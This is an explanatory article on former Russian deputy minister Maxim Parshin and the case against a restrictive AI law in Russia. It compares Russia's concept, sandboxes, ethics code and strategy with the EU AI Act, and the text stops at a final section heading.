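# Maxim Parshin's case against restrictive AI legislation in Russia

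## Who is Maxim Parshin, and what rules governed AI in Russia when he spoke?

Maxim Viktorovich Parshin is a former Russian official who served as a deputy minister of digital development from August 2018 until the summer of 2023. He is associated with the view that Russia should not soon adopt a comprehensive, restrictive law on artificial intelligence like the European Union's AI Act, a single statute that sets rules for AI across all sectors. Restrictive legislation works mainly through bans, mandatory checks and penalties. Governments can instead offer money, exemptions from existing rules, or voluntary codes.

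Russia had no comprehensive AI law while Parshin held office. It still had no systemic regulation of AI in February 2025, according to the www1.ru news report *Россия откладывает регулирование искусственного интеллекта на два года* ("Russia postpones the regulation of artificial intelligence for two years", 2025). Ordinary law did apply to AI. A hospital that fed patient records into a diagnostic program had to obey the personal data law, and under the Civil Code a car's owner was liable for injuries it caused, whether or not software was driving. For AI specifically, the state relied on a government concept for regulating AI and robotics, a law on experimental legal regimes, an ethics code and a national strategy. Only the law on experimental regimes could directly change what a company was allowed to do, and it was mainly used to loosen existing rules. A law on large foundation models,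 the general-purpose models on which other systems are built, came in July 2026, three years after Parshin left office.

### Parshin's post and remit

The government appointed Parshin in August 2018 to what is now the Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media (the Digital ministry, often called Mintsifry). Interfax's *Investigators asking court to arrest Deputy Digital Development Minister Parshin* (2023) lists his duties as developing information technology, creating favourable conditions for Russian IT companies, and training staff for the digital economy. He also handled the ministry's share of the federal budget and oversaw four telecommunications universities. Ministry slides from 18 May 2023, *Подготовка квалифицированных кадров для ИТ-отрасли* (Parshin, 2023), give an idea of his daily work. They cover the training of qualified staff for the IT industry and open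 with a chart showing employment in the industry rising from 631,000 to 761,000.

That list of duties does not mention AI by name. A different body, the Ministry of Economic Development, largely led the government's work on AI regulation in those years. It ran the federal AI project and administers the experimental regimes. Parshin spoke as the official charged with helping the IT industry grow, so a preference for light rules fits his job, and his words alone are weak evidence of what the government as a whole meant to legislate.

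His time in office ended with a criminal case. Investigators detained him in July 2023 and charged him with taking a large bribe. Interfax's *Prosecutors contest court's refusal to remand Russian Deputy Minister Parshin in custody* reports that a Moscow court put him under house arrest on 13 July, refusing the investigators' request to hold him in custody, and that prosecutors appealed. None of this was a finding of guilt. The ministry stopped awarding new IT development grants, which Parshin had supervised, and began auditing those of 2022 and 2023. By 6 September, Interfax's *Russian Digital Ministry to change procedure for issuance of grants* (2023) was calling him the "former" deputy head of the ministry. The minister, Maksut Shadayev, told reporters that day that the audit, still under way, had found no violations in how grants were allocated.

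Parshin no longer holds the post, although the database OpenSanctions still lists him as a deputy minister. Much of his portfolio went in December 2023 to Sergei Kuchushev, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years at the technology company Yandex. The ministry put Kuchushev in charge of IT industry policy, including state support for Russian software, according to Interfax's *Former Yandex, Ozon manager Kuchushev appointed Russian Deputy Digital Development Minister* (2023). Kuchushev left in May 2026 at his own request and became an adviser to the minister on IT taxation, according to Interfax's *Russian Deputy Digital Minister Kuchushev resigns* (2026). On the same day, the prime minister made Svetlana Karetskaya a deputy minister. Her responsibilities for finance and human resources, described in Interfax's *Russian Digital Ministry department head Karetskaya promoted to deputy minister*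 (2026), overlap with the budget side of Parshin's former work. The ministry's statements on AI after mid-2023 therefore came from other people, and anything Parshin said as a serving deputy minister predates the 2024 rewriting of the national strategy.

### The 2020 concept

The government approved its concept for regulating AI and robotics by an order of 19 August 2020, covering the period to 2024. In Russian administrative practice, a "concept" is a planning paper that sets out what kind of legislation ministries should prepare and what approach it should take. It places no duty on a developer, a hospital or a bank, and a citizen harmed by an AI system could not sue under it.

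Its purpose, according to *Regulatory*, a page on Russia's national AI portal, is to let the technology develop while respecting citizens' rights and ensuring the safety of individuals, society and the state. The same page gives a reason why these protections were politically necessary: in a survey by the Russian Public Opinion Research Center, 32 per cent of Russians did not trust AI technologies.

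The concept balances the two aims through a risk-based approach, in which obligations grow with the harm that a use of AI could do. Such an approach would place almost no obligations on a program that recommends songs but many on one that reads X-rays. The concept calls for restrictive rules where the use of AI brings an objectively high risk of harm to people, to human rights or to the interests of society and the state. Elsewhere it favours stimulating development, along with self-regulation and codes of ethics, so in effect anyone who proposes a ban has to justify it.

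The EU AI Act also grades its duties by risk, but it attaches binding duties and fines to high risks, whereas the 2020 Russian concept left the duties to later laws for each sector. Much of the document lists problems for those laws to solve, such as who is liable when an AI system injures someone, how far an official or a doctor may delegate a decision to software, and how developers can get training data without weakening the protection of personal data. It left most of the answers to the ministries.

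### Experimental legal regimes

An experimental legal regime, also called a regulatory sandbox, exempts a company from certain rules for a limited time so that it can test a technology under supervision. Russia's general law on such regimes dates from 31 July 2020 and took effect in January 2021. It covers digital innovation, including AI, in fields such as medicine, transport, farming, finance and public services.

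Traffic rules, for example, were written for vehicles with a human driver, so a company that tested a driverless truck would break them. Under the 2020 law, the company or a public body can propose a regime to the Ministry of Economic Development, which collects the opinions of the relevant regulators and business representatives. If the proposal passes this review, the government adopts a programme that specifies the rules to be set aside, their replacements, the territory, the participants and the period. The law as first passed capped the period at three years, with a possible one-year extension. For financial markets, the central bank takes the government's role. When the regime ends, the authorities assess the results and decide whether to write the special rules into general law or let them lapse.

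The programme applies only to participants, who are exempt from the listed rules in exchange for accepting conditions, such as reporting on the test and keeping to the agreed roads or clinics. In June 2023, weeks before Parshin's detention, operators began running highly automated trucks under such a regime on the M-11 motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg, with an engineer in the cab. Amendments of July 2024 also required participants who test AI to insure their liability for harm to other people's life, health or property.

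A separate law of April 2020 had already set up a five-year AI experiment in Moscow alone, starting on 1 July 2020. Companies that joined its register could, among other things, work with anonymised personal data under special terms.

In *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory*, an academic survey of the Russian approach, Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025) judge the regimes crucial for validating uses of AI and find them widely used in transport, health and logistics. In these areas, old safety rules hinder new products. A regime is much less useful where no rule exists. A company that wanted to release a chatbot in 2022 needed no exemption, because there were few rules to exempt it from. The sandbox therefore doesn't show how the state should treat a general-purpose product already on sale to millions of people.

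### The AI Ethics Code

The main Russian text for products of that kind was the AI Ethics Code, an example of soft law, which consists of codes, declarations and recommendations that no court or regulator can enforce. Buryaga and colleagues count Russia among the vast majority of countries that have chosen soft law for AI, and say its advantage is that it is flexible and avoids excessive administrative barriers.

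At the signing of the Code, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said that Vladimir Putin had asked the AI community in December 2020 to draft it, according to HSE, a Moscow university. A group of large Russian companies signed in late October 2021, and eight more joined at a conference shortly afterwards. Until then, only three Russian companies, including Sberbank and Yandex, had rules of this type, according to Kommersant (2021). Chernyshenko spoke of the need "to develop regulatory and ethical regulation of this sphere" so that citizens could feel confident that their rights were protected, and he did not present the Code as a replacement for law.

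The *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021) addresses "AI actors", a term that includes those who design, build, test, deploy or use an AI system. Its recommendations are for civilian systems only, not military ones, and apply only to ethical matters that Russian legislation and technical regulations do not already cover. Each new statute on AI therefore narrows the Code's scope. A later English edition, the *AI Ethics Code* (2023), also excludes matters covered by international rules and refers to "national" rather than Russian legislation, which suits a code by then meant to attract foreign signatories.

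Within that scope, the Code asks signatories to put human interests first, avoid discrimination, assess a system's risks before and during its use, and tell people when they are dealing with a machine if that affects their rights. It keeps humans responsible for the consequences. One clause, unusual for a corporate code of 2021, covers AI that could improve itself or match human abilities in general. It encourages signatories to cooperate in identifying threats from such systems and places their use under state control.

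According to its website, *AI Ethics Code*, the Code is nonbinding and adherence is voluntary. Signatories appoint an ethics officer, and a commission admits new members and issues recommendations on particular uses of AI. The commission can advise a company that ignores the Code, but it cannot fine the company or take a product off the market.

The Code's membership rose quickly. In 2023, the year Parshin left office, it had more than 200 member organisations, according to a notice on its news page, *AI Ethics Code*. On 18 September 2024 the National Center for Artificial Intelligence Development, a government body, announced 423, according to DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024). *From Principles to Practice*, a promotional article for a conference, puts the number by 2025 at over 900, including more than 50 international companies. The total also includes federal and regional government bodies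 and research institutions, so not all members are AI developers. These figures measure willingness to sign and don't show whether signatories behave differently afterwards, the issue critics of voluntary rules press hardest.

### The national AI strategy

Putin approved the national AI strategy, which runs to 2030, by Decree No. 490 of 10 October 2019. Ministries must draw up programmes and budgets to meet its goals, and it influences state-owned companies through their own plans. For private developers, it is mostly a source of grants and training places. The 2019 text set a goal of creating a flexible legal system for AI by 2030, to guarantee the safety of the population and stimulate the technology's development.

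Decree No. 124 of 15 February 2024 rewrote much of the strategy. By then generative AI, which produces text and images, was widely used, and sanctions had made advanced chips hard for Russian companies to buy. The new version added measurable targets. Russia is to raise its computing power for AI to at least one exaflop by 2030, from 0.073 in 2022, and to train 15,500 AI graduates a year, up from about 3,000. The share of citizens who trust AI is to rise from 55 to 80 per cent, which gives the government a reason to care about safeguards even as it pushes for rapid adoption.

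The decree's passages on regulation keep the direction set in 2020 and state it more explicitly. They call for a comprehensive system of legal regulation for AI. This could consist of many sectoral acts, as the decree neither requires a single statute nor rules one out. Its principle of risk-based regulation is that the detail and character of any new rule should match the level of risk the particular technology creates. Another principle bars delegating responsible moral choices to AI systems, including decisions that could affect a person's life or health, and requires that a human being or legal entity always answer for the consequences. These principles are instructions to those who write the laws, so a patient could not enforce them against a clinic until a statute adopted them.

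The update also added new definitions to Russian policy, including one for large foundation models. These are models with at least one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that serve as a basis for other software and can perform many different tasks. In 2024 the definition carried no duties and identified the models whose development the state wanted to support. Legislators could also use its numerical threshold to regulate some models and leave the rest alone.

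## What did Parshin say against a restrictive AI law, and how does the EU AI Act differ?

No statement by Parshin about an AI law is easy to find in Russian or English. His views on the EU AI Act, Russian developers' need for light rules, the risk-based approach and the AI Ethics Code are undocumented, although a conference recording or trade publication may contain a remark. The case against restrictive AI legislation is therefore only attributed to him, and the reasons for it have to come from other people.

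### His remark on internet rules

Parshin's one traceable remark on regulation concerns the internet. He made it on 7 April 2021, while he was a deputy minister, at an annual Moscow forum of officials, companies and academics. He told a session on global digital cooperation that internet governance requires a global consensus that leads to a global pact. The Russian Internet Governance Forum's *Meeting Report 2021* (2021) quotes him as adding, "It is important to designate a body within the UN". That body would develop legal regulations and standards and put them into effect. He thought the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, was the most suitable platform.

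So Parshin did not object to all binding rules for digital technology. But the remark is weak evidence of his views on AI. Russia had long wanted to move authority over the internet from ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates domain names, to a body in which states vote, and a Russian deputy minister could be expected to repeat this position. He could also consistently want international law for the internet and light domestic law for AI, because a global pact binds foreign competitors too, while much of the burden of a national statute falls on domestic companies.

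Parshin is not listed as a participant in the forum's session on AI and ethics that same afternoon. The clearest case for voluntary rules there came from Andrey Neznamov, the best-documented early advocate of that approach. He worked for Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that is one of Russia's main AI developers and would have been bound by a strict law. Neznamov called self-regulation and the development of ethical principles "the most reasonable approach" and said that Sberbank was working on a universal Russian code, which became the AI Ethics Code six months later. In *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?*, Neznamov and his Sberbank colleagues Chache and Churilova (2025) observe that Russia did not follow the EU in adopting a single comprehensive act.

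### The argument for waiting

The case against an early, restrictive and comprehensive law can be stated as four premises and a conclusion. Parshin is not on record as holding any of them.

1. AI is changing too quickly for legislators to define well what they would be regulating.
2. Binding duties adopted now would slow Russian developers by more than the reduction in harm is worth.
3. Ordinary law, experimental legal regimes and the Ethics Code can keep harm within bounds in the meantime.
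4. Russia loses little by waiting and can learn from the mistakes of countries that legislate first.

Therefore Russia should not soon adopt a comprehensive, restrictive AI law.

A front-page editorial in Nezavisimaya gazeta (2024), a Moscow daily, argued for the first two premises days after the EU Act entered into force. It called the subject of such rules "so far quite amorphous" and warned that putting pressure on it at this stage could leave Russia behind technologically. The editorial compared the danger to the late-1940s campaigns against Soviet geneticists and cyberneticists. That comparison is strained, because those campaigns condemned whole sciences on ideological grounds, and a duty to check a program for bias doesn't. The editorial was also aimed mainly at ethical norms, including a university's declaration of AI principles. Its argument therefore counts against the Ethics Code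 too, so anyone who offers the Code as the alternative to a law can't use all of it.

*European Artificial Intelligence Act* (Stepanyan, 2021) makes a more exact argument. Armen Stepanyan wrote it from the Ministry of Economic Development, which led the government's work on AI rules. The European Commission's first draft of the Act relied on terms that call for judgement, such as "intended purpose", "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and "significant change". European product-safety law already used similar wording. In Russia, he wrote, the personal data law was the only major digital statute built on risk, there was little court practice on it, and the regulator, Roskomnadzor, took a formal approach aimed at fining companies. He advised against importing such terms for the time being.

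Stepanyan's point is about institutions more than technology. The same sentence in a statute can be workable where regulators have explained it and arbitrary where they haven't, and he predicted that without more legal certainty developers would "feel insecure or even afraid". His remedy was for courts and regulators to issue guidance and build up a body of practice. His argument therefore supports a delay only if the state uses the time to do that work.

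The EU's experience offers some support for the fourth premise. The Commission's April 2021 draft had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add a chapter on them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A country that had copied the 2021 text would have ended up with a law with a large gap. But the EU closed the gap before its law took effect, so having an unfinished bill did not stop legislators from learning. The premise also leaves out the harm people suffer while legislators wait, and the difficulty of imposing rules once companies have built products and contracts around their absence.

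The argument's conclusion depends on which premises one accepts. The first and fourth weaken as the technology becomes better understood and other countries' results come in, so they support only the claim that Russia should not legislate soon. Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, argued this way in February 2025 when he ruled out AI regulation for two years, www1.ru reported. Opposing a comprehensive statute at any date would require showing that medicine, transport and finance differ so much that each needs its own rules. Opposing every AI law would require the third premise to hold permanently. The wording attributed to Parshin opposes only legislating soon, comprehensively or restrictively. It leaves room for narrow laws on particular uses and for a general law that mainly supports developers. Interfax's *AI law necessary in Russia* (2024) reports that at least one prominent member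 of parliament backed a separate AI law that would not hamper development.

### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It classifies AI systems mainly by how they are used, so the same software can be subject to strict requirements in a hospital and none in a video game.

The EU AI Act bans a short list of uses outright, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use real-time facial recognition in public, with narrow exceptions such as the search for a missing child. Stepanyan noted that Russian authorities also promote street cameras as a way to find missing children but do not ban other uses, which he considered a gap in privacy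 protection. He called the ban on social scoring "positive". A Russian official could be wary of much of the Act and still see merit in some of its bans.

High-risk systems, the tier below the banned ones, may be sold if the provider, meaning the company that places the system on the market, meets set duties. These systems include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, policing and safety-critical products. The provider must manage the system's risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the system to log its operation and allow human oversight. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance and needs no outside approval. The Act imposes lighter disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes, and almost no duties for spam filters.

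The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of those models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

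Fines are graded in the same way. The maximum for a banned use is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models, it is €15 million or 3 per cent, again whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for new general-purpose models since August 2025. Models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The 2024 text set the same date for most high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards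 companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Supporters of waiting can fairly cite this, because the Commission, which had proposed the law, concluded that the law's central part was due too early.

The Act and Russian policy are both risk-based, but they differ on whether a high risk should trigger a legal duty before anyone is hurt, and how soon. The EU wanted a single statute partly because 27 national laws would have split its market and made it harder for small companies to expand across borders. Russia can legislate sector by sector without splitting its market, because Moscow can make laws for the whole country.

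The EU AI Act covers foreign providers that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce results used there. Stepanyan expected this reach to raise as many questions as the EU's data protection law had. Light rules at home help companies whose customers are in Russia, but a Russian exporter would have to meet the European duties whatever the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, decided.

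### A hiring tool under both sets of rules

Suppose a company trains a program on an employer's past hiring decisions to rank job applicants by their CVs. If that employer rarely hired people from certain districts, the program may learn to mark down applicants from those districts, even if nobody intends it. Stepanyan gives postal codes as an example of seemingly neutral information that can stand in for ethnicity. He noted in 2021 that AI already played a crucial part in recruitment in Moscow and St Petersburg.

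Under the EU Act, the ranking program is a high-risk system. Before selling it, the provider would have to look for such a bias in the data, take suitable steps to correct it, and register the program in an EU database. The employer would have to assign a trained person to oversee the program, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is in use. An applicant rejected on the basis of its output could ask for an explanation of the program's role in the decision. If the program also judged applicants' emotions from video interviews, the ban on emotion recognition at work would apply, since the Commission's guidelines extend that ban to recruitment.

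In Russia in 2024, no AI-specific law applied to the program, but other laws protected the applicant. The Labour Code forbids discrimination in hiring and requires an employer to explain a refusal in writing within seven working days of a written request. The applicant can then go to court. The personal data law forbids using automated processing alone to make decisions that affect a person's rights, unless the person has consented in writing or a federal law allows it. An employer who relies on such consent must explain how the decision is made and consider any objection within 30 days. If the program's maker had signed the *AI Ethics Code*, it had also accepted principles of non-discrimination and risk assessment, but no court would enforce them.

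| | EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | Russian rules in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Check for bias before sale | Legal duty of the provider | Voluntary, under the Ethics Code |
| Telling applicants about the tool | Legal duty of the employer | Written consent needed if the decision is fully automated |
| Human oversight | Legal duty, designed into the system | Not required if the applicant consents in writing |
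| Remedy for the applicant | Explanation of the tool's role, complaint to a regulator | Written reasons for refusal, objection, court claim |
| Penalty for skipping the check | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | None |

The largest difference is who has to discover bias in a hiring program. The EU AI Act puts that duty on the company that holds the data. A rejected applicant in Russia can sue, but sees only one refusal and cannot compare it with others, so this right helps only someone who already suspects the program. An employer in Russia could also avoid the rule on automated decisions by having a recruiter approve the ranking, even after a brief look.

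In 2024, the EU and Russia differed less in practice than in their legislation, because the EU AI Act's duties for hiring tools did not yet apply. A job applicant in Berlin relied on data protection and anti-discrimination law, much like one in Kazan. But the EU had already enacted the duties, so a company designing a hiring tool could prepare for them.

### The position and the 2024 strategy

Russia rewrote its national AI strategy in February 2024, after Parshin had left office, but the position attributed to him mostly agrees with it. Both combine rules proportionate to risk with a strong emphasis on the growth of Russian AI. The strategy also sets no early date for a single AI law. In May 2024, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko spoke of creating a "regulatory paradise" for local developers, according to TASS.

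Parshin's position conflicts with the strategy if it becomes opposition to any AI law. The strategy calls for a person or company always to be responsible for what an AI system does, and voluntary codes cannot ensure this because companies can decline to sign them. Some legislation would therefore be needed. It is unclear how much a case like the hiring tool would require, since rejecting a job application is not clearly one of the moral choices the strategy reserves for people.

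The strategy also resembles the EU Act in singling out large general-purpose models, but its threshold is much lower, at one billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A one-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Russian definition therefore includes many models far too small for the EU's strictest duties. A later law that attached duties to the same threshold would apply to many more companies than the few that train the largest systems.

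## Would a strict law hold back Russian developers, and can voluntary rules replace it?

A strict AI law would burden developers somewhat. The case for waiting holds only if that burden is large compared with the harm the law would prevent, and if codes, sandboxes and ordinary law can keep the harm tolerable in the meantime.

### How binding rules could slow developers

Under a European-style law, much of what the company selling the hiring program would spend on bias tests and documentation would be the same for ten customers as for ten thousand. If the expense came to 10 million roubles a year, it would take 10% of the revenue of a firm earning 100 million roubles, but only 0.01% for a firm earning 100 billion. Such duties would therefore be a greater burden for small developers than for Sberbank.

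Delay could do more damage than the direct expense of compliance. A company that must finish checks before a launch may lose customers to a rival that has no such duty, and a company unsure how a regulator will interpret the law may drop the product. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that companies usually have too little incentive to innovate and that overly strict regulation worsens this underinvestment and reduces experimentation, though this general argument does not establish how strict is too strict.

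According to www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law*, the Russian authorities also fear that too many restrictions on a market that makes up about 2 per cent of the world total would push companies and specialists to other jurisdictions. The article names no official and claims, without figures, that strict rules have driven specialists out of the EU and China.

Because Russia's market share is small, a company loses less revenue by leaving, but only if it can sell elsewhere, which sanctions make harder for Russian firms. A developer that moved its office abroad but kept its Russian customers might still be subject to the law, since a statute can cover anyone who sells in the country, as the EU's does. Individual programmers can move more easily. Many left Russia in 2022 because of the war and mobilisation, when the country had no strict AI law.

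### The bankers' warnings

Some of the most prominent opponents of strict rules work in finance. At a congress of the Association of Banks of Russia in May 2026, central bank governor Elvira Nabiullina called overregulation "the main risk right now" for AI, according to Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026). She accepted that the law should define basic concepts and encourage Russian models. But she warned that "everything will just come to a standstill here" if the state began restricting AI in detail because of risks that she thought not everyone understood.

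Andrei Kostin, the head of the state bank VTB, asked for "maximally liberal legislation" and said Russia was unfortunately fond of extreme restrictions. He said Russia lagged far behind the United States and China, and that Chinese letters still appeared "whatever we do", apparently referring to Russian products built on Chinese models. Alfa Bank's chief executive, Vladimir Verkhoshinsky, went further, saying that regulating AI at this stage was unnecessary and, professionally speaking, impossible.

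They spoke two months after the Digital ministry published a draft law that would impose duties on market participants. Kostin and Verkhoshinsky run companies that could have to comply with it. Nabiullina does not sell AI, but her institution supervises the financial sector and had already chosen voluntary rules for it, so a detailed federal law could take decisions away from her institution. In the remarks that Interfax reported, none of the three gave a figure or named a product that regulation had stopped.

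Kostin's comparison with China is also hard to reconcile with his conclusion. China has some of the world's toughest AI rules and 40 per cent of AI patent filings, according to *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CEPA. Patent filings are a poor measure of quality, and CEPA calls Chinese enforcement lax. So China is evidence that an AI industry can grow under rules that are strict on paper, but little evidence of how it would fare if officials enforced them strictly.

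### What the Digital ministry expects compliance to cost

In August 2026 the Digital ministry estimated that its planned AI controls would cost businesses almost 3 billion roubles, according to CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* (2026) ("Ozon and Wildberries will save Russians from dangerous AI"). The preliminary estimate accompanied a draft government decree that would make the ministry the single centre of control over AI safety. It covers AI developers, the owners of AI services, and the operators of AI systems, including online marketplaces. Business lobbyists tried to have marketplaces removed from the list because of rising costs. The ministry refused, and experts backed it, saying that ordinary people encounter AI's harmful effects mainly through online shopping.

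Many of the companies paying would not be AI laboratories. The ministry's March draft law used the same categories, and according to the law firm KKMP, a business counts as an operator even if it only connects to someone else's model or adds its own prompts, filters or interface. If it then opens the service to outside users, it is also a service owner. The developers' share must therefore be less than 3 billion roubles.

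The figure still doesn't show what a European-style law would cost. It is for a decree that mainly grants powers, so the eventual expense depends on the rules the ministry writes with them. The ministry also had a reason to keep the figure low, because it was asking for those powers. A sum of companies' expenses would not normally include the value of products that nobody launches.

Even so, the estimated cost of 3 billion roubles is small beside the planned support. In September 2026 CNews reported plans for tax deductions of up to 20 billion roubles for each company that develops large Russian foundation models, which is more than six times the estimated cost to all affected groups combined. But a marketplace or start-up that builds on another firm's model would have to comply without getting the deduction.

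### Chips, money and data

Russian developers face obstacles that a light law would not remove. Sanctions restrict their access to advanced chips, and public funding is limited. The Kremlin allocated 5.2 billion roubles (about $57 million) to AI research in 2024, according to *Russia China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence for Dictators* (2024), an opinion piece in The Moscow Times. The US government spent fifty times as much in 2022, and American venture capital firms spent seven times more than that.

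The average cost of deploying a leading language model in Russia has also risen, from 13.7 million roubles in 2025 to 38.8 million in the summer of 2026, according to MWS Cloud calculations reported by CNews. MWS Cloud sells cloud services, so it is not a neutral source. If its figures are roughly right, the added cost of about 120 deployments equals the ministry's entire estimate of compliance costs.

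The Bank of Russia's consultation paper of November 2025 describes better access to data as the key condition for the growth of AI in finance. It proposes work on a legal basis for intermediaries through which firms could share data, which would mean more law, but law that enables rather than restricts.

The most direct evidence on regulation comes from two surveys that Neznamov and colleagues cite. In 2021, 35 per cent of Russian AI developers considered regulation a major obstacle to progress in AI. By 2023, when a government AI centre ran the survey with the Russian Public Opinion Research Center, the share had fallen to 22 per cent. Most developers evidently had bigger concerns, but they were answering under light rules, so the result could equally mean that light rules were working or that regulation matters little.

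Growth figures have the same weakness. Russian companies and public bodies spent 95 per cent more on adopting and using AI in 2025 than the year before, according to research by the consultancy FinExpertiza, reported by CNews. The country had no general AI law that year, but nobody knows what spending would have been with one. Comparing earlier and later years doesn't help much. Martynova and Shcherbovich (2024), in *Digital transformation in Russia*, find that the sanctions after February 2022 strongly influenced the government's IT regulation and its dealings with companies. Sanctions changed both the rules and the developers' prospects, so it is hard to tell how much the rules themselves affected developers.

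No available study isolates the effect of regulation on Russian developers. *Balancing the tradeoff between regulation and innovation for artificial intelligence*, by Chan, Papyshev and Yarime, examines the question theoretically, using a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of how parties respond to one another's choices. In the model, a government that wants to maximise consumers' actual welfare should regulate strictly when foreign competition is either strong or weak, and lightly when it is in between. Minimal regulation makes sense only for a government with another aim, such as maximising innovation or domestic producers' gains. According to a summary by the researchers' university in Hong Kong (HKUST, 2025), the paper places Russia with Britain among the self-regulating countries.

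Where Russia falls on the model's scale is debatable, because the withdrawal of Western companies weakened foreign competition while freely downloadable Chinese models strengthened it. The model supports waiting only if Russia is in the middle, and would favour strict rules at either extreme.

### The "regulatory gift"

Parshin's case also relies on voluntary rules. The most thorough criticism of them is Papyshev and Yarime's *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (2022), which draws on 50 interviews with Russian policymakers, AI company representatives and academics to examine how the country came to rely on unenforceable ethical principles. Papyshev and Yarime presented an early version of the argument in September 2021, a month before companies signed the AI Ethics Code, so their criticism applies to the voluntary approach as a whole, not just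 the code.

Papyshev and Yarime conclude that large Russian technology companies strongly influenced the policy. The companies saw a chance to avoid oversight and "washed out" the concrete measures. The government was also lifting regulatory barriers to protect the local IT sector from sanctions.

Russia's relaxed oversight of AI has been called a regulatory gift. A government makes such a gift when it deliberately relaxes oversight because it believes the public will benefit, whereas in regulatory capture an industry bends the regulator to its own ends. Russian officials thought that local innovation would do more for the public than consumer protection. The danger is ethics washing, in which a company advertises its principles without changing its conduct. A company that signs a voluntary code gains a good reputation and remains free to ignore any principle that costs it money.

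Papyshev (2023) outlines a follow-up in which the two researchers examine why companies fail to comply voluntarily. Safeguards compete with profit, some companies don't know about the ethical issues, no outsider poses a credible threat, and some principles are technically infeasible. The maker of the hiring program has at least two of these reasons to skip a bias test, since the test costs money and rejected applicants can't tell that it was skipped.

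In six case studies, from the chemical industry to healthcare, Papyshev also found that people who worked with AI every day developed habits for handling it, and these became informal rules that provided some restraint. The ethical documents had no practical effect on what they did. This suggests that workplaces can develop rules for AI without a law, though informal rules among staff do little for a customer or job applicant outside the company.

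Interviews are good evidence of how a policy came about, but they can't show how much harm it allowed or whether signatories treat people better than other companies do. The study also predates the wide use of chatbots, and relations between the state and the industry have changed since. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that leading technology companies were still discussing draft by-laws on AI with the regulator in August 2026. But the Digital ministry turned down the marketplaces' request for an exemption that month, so the state doesn't always give companies what they ask for.

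### The defence of gradual rules

Papyshev later gave soft rules a qualified defence in *Fugazi regulation for AI* (Papyshev and Chan, 2024), which uses a slang word for "fake" to describe vague principles with no means of enforcement. In the paper's economic model, a government can reasonably tolerate such principles while it cannot yet tell harmful uses of a technology from harmless ones, since some companies may behave ethically anyway. This justification is strongest early in a technology's development and weakens as the state learns to recognise harm, so the model supports voluntary rules as a temporary measure.

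Buryaga and colleagues, of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, reach a similar position on legal grounds. They argue that no single federal law could currently regulate the many different AI technologies, and that drafting one artificially would hold back development. They want legislators to proceed in stages. They also agree that one cannot design legal regulation for "things whose operating principles are not fully understood". Taken literally, this would rule out too much. States regulated many medicines by testing their results long before anyone knew how they worked, and a regulator can test a hiring program's results in the same way.

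Their better argument is that soft law can gain force. The state can make financial support conditional on following the Ethics Code, companies can write its principles into their internal rules and contracts, and legislators can later turn a principle into a statute. Each step would add the outside pressure that Papyshev and Yarime found missing.

Neznamov and colleagues defend what they call a hybrid approach, which combines statutes, ethics and technical standards. All three work for Sberbank, which has a direct interest in avoiding a strict general law, but their examples are easy to check and several are binding rules. Medical AI needs state registration before use. Since 2023, websites have had to disclose that they use recommendation algorithms, and they may not use ones that violate people's rights. On this account, voluntary rules fill the gaps between sectoral laws rather than replace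 law, and whether they suffice depends on how large those gaps are.

Buryaga and colleagues counted 16 experimental regimes in 2025, 13 of which concerned unmanned vehicles. The hiring program fell under no such regime and didn't need to be registered.

Finance offers the most favourable conditions for voluntary rules. In July 2025 the Bank of Russia sent financial institutions an advisory code of ethics. The central bank's *Five principles for using AI* (2025) summarises the code as human-centricity, fairness, transparency, security and responsible risk management. Under the code, banks should tell customers when they are dealing with AI, let them refuse, and regularly check the quality of their systems. Stanislav Korop, a central bank official, said soft regulation was the most appropriate option for the Russian market "at the current stage".

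The central bank has since announced that it will monitor whether institutions follow the code. A bank that ignores the code breaks no law, but it goes against the wishes of the authority that licenses it. Few other Russian users of AI have such a supervisor, so success in finance would not show that a voluntary code works for recruitment agencies or online shops.

Gradual rule-making also requires the state to keep making rules. Neznamov and colleagues report that Russia had carried out more than half of the provisions of its 2020 concept by late 2024, when the document was about to expire. That is real progress, but many provisions were still undone after four years. The Association for Artificial Intelligence, a body of companies in the AI market, then drafted a new concept to run until 2030.

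## Did the State Duma and the government follow the course he recommended?

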